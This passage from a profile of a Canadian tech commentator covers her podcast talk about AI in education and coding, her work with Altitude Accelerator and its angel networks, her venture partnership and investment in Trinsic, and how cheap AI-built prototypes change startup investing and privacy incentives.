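Jones asked whether this was the same argument people once had about calculators. Hu thought AI was different, because a person using a calculator still has to know what addition is, while a student can simply paste the question into a chatbot. Jones had read about a student who finished essays in two hours with AI instead of twelve, and she blamed the education system's emphasis on grades as well as the students. A student who cares only about the grade has no reason to spend the extra ten hours. Hu suggested spoken exams, and laboratory work where the student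 has to produce the right compound.

They found a similar problem in software, where Hu described junior developers who couldn't explain their AI-generated code. Jones suggested that testers could take on a larger role. Hu replied that testers were already busy, and that sending faulty code back and forth could cost more than having people write it. AI has become much better at coding since then, so the costs will have changed, but developers still can't check code they can't explain.

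At the end of the conversation, Hu cited a memo in which Shopify's chief executive told managers to show why AI couldn't do a job before they hired a person for it. She found the memo intimidating, and thought employers should first learn what AI can't do and clean up their data. Jones agreed, and said that when a company misses its revenue targets at the end of the year, its staff are usually the most exposed.

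## Work with startups and investors

Jones also helps run programmes for young companies at Altitude Accelerator, the organisation behind Tech Uncensored, and she invests in startups herself. Both roles put her in contact with founders who are still deciding what data their products will collect, when plans are easy to change.

### From an idea to a first investor

Altitude Accelerator is a non-profit based in Brampton, near Toronto. It traces its origins to a partnership between the University of Toronto Mississauga, the Mississauga Board of Trade and Ontario's economic development ministry (Altitude Accelerator, 2025). In *Founders and Funders 2026*, Jones (2026) explained that staff first assess how far each company has got and what it needs, then select those that are ready for a programme. She added that the accelerator keeps its groups small so that founders get individual attention.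 The 2026 graduating group had thirteen companies, according to Altitude Accelerator's *Founders & Funders* (2026).

Founders with only an idea can take RevUP, a self-paced course in which they build a business model canvas, a one-page summary of who will buy the product and how the company will make money. Market Readiness is a 12-week programme for companies that have a product and want to grow. Investor Readiness, an invitation-only programme, helps companies that have some customers or users prepare to pitch to venture capital (VC) firms, which invest other people's money in startups in return for shares. In 2023 the accelerator also had a sales and marketing programme called Incubator. It is no longer listed, and Market Readiness seems to have replaced it.

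Much of the preparation for investors is financial. If investors value a startup at $2 million and put in $500,000 for new shares, the company is then worth $2.5 million and they own a fifth of it. At a valuation of $1 million, the same $500,000 would buy them a third. A company that spends $25,000 a month more than it earns can last 20 months on that money, a period known as its runway. Before they pay, investors carry out due diligence, which means checking the accounts, the contracts and who owns what.

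### Innovations manager

According to Altitude Accelerator's undated announcement of her appointment, Jones's job is to support the Incubator and Investor Readiness programmes and connect the people involved in them. She was hosting the accelerator's podcast by about the second half of 2022, because one episode discusses a $350 million investment in WeWork founder Adam Neumann as recent news. An investment announcement from June 2022 still described her as chief executive of ArCompany, so she may have joined the accelerator that summer or held both positions for a while.

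She said she took the job because she had "walked in the shoes" of founders and wanted to help them reach their goals. She also thought the world needed new solutions to problems with the environment, data privacy and security, and the arrival of 5G mobile networks. She hoped startups would do something useful about privacy, but she didn't say she would judge every company by how it treated personal data.

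Jones still seems to be Altitude Accelerator's innovations manager. The host biography for *How Canadian Businesses Can Accelerate AI Adoption?*, episode 68 of the accelerator's podcast, says she "currently" holds the post, but such biographies often go out of date, and this one repeats phrases from the original announcement, including "she will be the liaison". Her report on the accelerator's June 2026 event is better evidence that she was still working with it.

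### Brampton Angels and Altitude Angels

Angel investors put their own money into early-stage companies, often before a VC firm would consider investing. In March 2023, a group of them launched Brampton Angels, a members-only non-profit. Altitude Accelerator's *Brampton Angels Now Accepting Applications from Startup Founders and Angel Investors* (2023) names Louis Sapi, chief executive of HS & Partners, as chairman and investor Ana Misra as treasurer. Altitude Accelerator handles the group's administration.

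The group also relies on the accelerator to find companies. The accelerator screens founders who apply, and members see the ones who get through. Members can also mentor founders and introduce them to other investors. The accelerator thus both teaches founders and helps them reach investors. In June 2026, 15 founders each had three minutes to pitch at the accelerator's event, and the audience's favourite, Pyko, won a chance to present to the angels the following week.

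The angel group changed its name to Altitude Angels between June 2025 and June 2026. Altitude Accelerator's *Altitude Angels* describes a network covering Brampton, Mississauga, Caledon and the wider Toronto area. The accelerator's 2025 announcement identifies one portfolio company, Panaxium, which is developing treatments that stimulate the nervous system to help people recover from strokes and brain injuries. The announcement doesn't give the amount the angels invested.

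Jones's known role in the group is writing about it. Altitude Accelerator published her announcement of the group's new name, in which she promised the "same team". She later introduced the group's new partner, the accounting firm MNP. None of these pages lists her as an officer or member.

In 2025 the accelerator and the investment firm Preference Capital also set up Summit Edge, a company that pools money from several investors. Preference Capital's founder, Andrew Opala, chaired the accelerator's board at the time. According to Altitude Accelerator's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the minimum investment is C$10,000, the proposed term is five years, and the plan is to back three companies. Summit Edge is open to wealthy investors and to some people with relevant professional experience, who can invest up to C$30,000 a year.

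Pooling reduces the risk, but investing in only three companies is still risky. If 30 people put in C$10,000 each, each company gets C$100,000. If two fail and the third triples in value, the investors get back what they put in, minus any fees, after perhaps five years.

### Venture partner at MATR Ventures

Cognitive World calls Jones a "venture partner" without naming a fund. NFX's *Investing Profile*, an entry in a database of startup investors, lists the fund as MATR Ventures. A venture partner usually works with a fund part-time, finding companies or advising them, and isn't one of the partners who run it. The profile doesn't include Jones's start date or duties.

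Giselle Melo, a technology entrepreneur, founded MATR Ventures, which says it invests in companies working on applied AI, robotics, computer chips and similar technologies for energy, cybersecurity, finance and health. These companies are usually past the angel investment stage. The fund invests up to $1 million, according to the University of Toronto.

NFX records one investment by Jones, in the digital identity company Trinsic. She seems to have invested in her own name. In *Trinsic Raises 8.5m for decentralized identity platform*, Trinsic's chief executive, Riley Hughes, listed her among the angel investors and didn't mention MATR among the funds. TechBuzz News' *Trinsic raises $8.5 million seed round* (2022) dates the announcement to 29 June 2022. Neither article gives the size of her stake.

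Trinsic fits closely with Jones's views on data. It sold software for building digital wallets that people control. A government or university signs a digital credential, such as a proof of age or a degree, and the person keeps it in the wallet. When a website needs to check a detail, the person presents the credential and the site verifies the signature. A well-designed system can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing their date of birth, so the site has less personal data to store, sell or lose.

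By 2024 Trinsic had switched to helping companies accept digital IDs, and it later sold the wallet platform to Dentity, another identity company, according to Trinsic. Part of the reason for the change may be that a wallet isn't much use until plenty of businesses accept what is in it. Jones's one recorded investment was in a product that gave people more control over their data but that the company no longer makes.

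### "Underestimated founders"

Cognitive World's profile also says that Jones "invests in Underestimated Founders". She explained the term in Altitude Accelerator's *Defying Investment Odds and VC Bias for Underestimated Female Founders* and credited it to Melo. She said underestimated founders haven't had the opportunities others have had but would do just as well with them. She was talking mainly about women and people from ethnic minorities.

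The word "underestimated" implies that investors have misjudged these founders, so someone who judges them correctly can make money, whereas "disadvantaged" would suggest that investors should help them out of fairness. Melo expected people from minority groups to make up half of North America's population by 2031, and wanted to invest in the businesses they were building before others did.

Melo's investment case depends on population growth and on other investors turning down companies as promising as the ones they back. Jones offered some evidence of the latter, citing a study she attributed to "Kapoor". It found that investors tend to ask men how large the business could become and women what could go wrong. Founders who were asked about growth were six times as likely to receive funding. This is suggestive, though investors may also ask more about risk when a company really is riskier.

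Azar Azad, whose company AI VALI uses AI to analyse endoscopy images, gave an example on the same episode. Azad makes cautious financial forecasts and avoids the "hockey stick", a chart in which sales suddenly rise sharply. An investor still asked how the company could possibly sell 100 devices. The investor seems to have given Azad no credit for this caution, which should make a founder more credible.

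Jones also said that fewer than 3 per cent of female founders receive venture funding. Figures of this size usually refer to the share of venture money that goes to companies founded only by women, not the share of female founders who receive funding. That share of money depends on how many women start companies and how much they ask for, as well as on how investors treat them. Bryan Duarte of BlackTech Capital, another guest, wanted Canadian funds to publish separate figures for Black, Indigenous and Latino founders, because existing reports group them together. Those figures would help to test Melo's argument, which Jones's own record can't do because it contains only one deal.

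### Advice for a bad year

In early 2024, Jones and Taylor McAuliffe asked eight investors and advisers what the year would bring. Forbes first published the result, and the accelerator republished it in three parts. Startups had raised money easily in 2021, when interest rates were very low. By January 2024 the Bank of Canada's rate was 5 per cent, and investors could earn a decent return without taking much risk. *Is 2024 The Year of Investor Restraint and Startup Resilience?* (McAuliffe and Jones, 2024) described investors still recovering from a period of buying for fear of missing out.

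The advice was mostly to make money last. In the second part, Duarte said the best founders now planned for 18 months to two years between fundraising rounds. In the third part, Shambhavi Mishra of the investment firm Antler told founders to concentrate on getting capital and extending their runway, and not to fixate on their valuation. In the example above, a founder who accepts the lower valuation gives up an extra 13 per cent of the company, which is a lot, but running out of money in month five would be far worse. Glenn Nishimura, who advises companies on managing staff, warned that founders who had once worried about keeping a good culture while growing from 50 people to 200 now had to do it while shrinking from 50 to 20.

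The forecasts were fairly accurate. Interest rates fell during 2024, as McAuliffe and Jones expected, and AI attracted enormous investment. The forecasts for clean technology were too optimistic. Duarte pointed founders to the US Inflation Reduction Act and its roughly $400 billion for reducing emissions, but in 2025 Congress cut back many of the law's tax credits. Several of the experts also predicted success for the fields they invested in. Shirley Speakman, for example, expected climate technology to do well and is a senior partner at a clean technology fund.

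Melo, one of the eight, said that large firms were withdrawing from early deals, which left openings for "niche investors". MATR is one such investor. The accelerator's copies of the series describe Melo's position at MATR but don't mention Jones's connection to the fund or Jones's job at the accelerator. Jones may not have joined MATR by then. Each copy does end with an invitation to apply for the accelerator's programmes, so readers can see who is publishing it.

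### When anyone can build a prototype

Jones returned to the subject of investment in *Have General Purpose Models Changed the Rules for Startup Investment?*, which Altitude Accelerator published by mid-2026. She begins with how large language models have upended software development. With "vibe coding", a person describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes it, so anyone with a good idea can produce a working prototype.

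This matters to investors because a prototype used to be useful evidence about a startup. If it took two engineers six months to build, it showed that the founder could recruit engineers and finish a difficult job, and that a competitor would need about six months to catch up. A prototype built in a weekend shows much less, and a competitor can copy it just as quickly. Investors then have to look for things a model can't produce on request, such as paying customers. Similarly, the funding panel at the accelerator's 2026 event told founders that customers and revenue make investment much easier to get, and that knowing an industry well isn't enough without a team that can deliver.

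Cheap software also lowers founders' costs, so some will need less outside money or none. That could help the founders Jones calls underestimated, who have the most trouble raising it. But if investors respond by asking for customers first, founders who can't afford to work unpaid while they find them will still be at a disadvantage.

When competitors can copy a company's software, its data becomes one of the few things they can't copy. This is bad for privacy, because an investor may prefer the startup that has collected the most information about its users, which gives founders a reason to collect more than the product needs. The retailer has the same incentive, but a startup may want the data to impress investors before it has any other use for it.

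### Privacy in the advice and the selection

Altitude Accelerator's advice to founders includes privacy. Jones has interviewed founders of privacy companies and written about data security for the accelerator, which also published her colleague Mehr Sokhanda's guide to the legal and privacy limits on building with AI agents. Its *2025 Annual General Report* says the accelerator gave founders more guidance that year on using language models and agents, but doesn't say how much of this concerned privacy. Jones also interviewed Hughes about digital identity in the accelerator's *Episode 44 Trinsic*. Trinsic had publicly named her as an investor in 2022.

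Privacy seems to play a much smaller part in how the accelerator chooses companies. Its published descriptions mention a company's stage, needs and customers. The workshops for Summit Edge applicants cover valuation, governance, due diligence and the "data room", a shared folder of company documents for investors to inspect. Staff may well ask founders about personal data in interviews, but the stated requirements don't mention it.

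The 2024 series has a similar gap. McAuliffe and Jones call ethics in AI "a vital and urgent necessity" and list privacy, security and fairness among the risks. Mishra adds that regulation may be coming. But the third part, which gives the experts' advice to founders, covers cash, growth, staff and climate grants, and doesn't discuss how to handle personal data.
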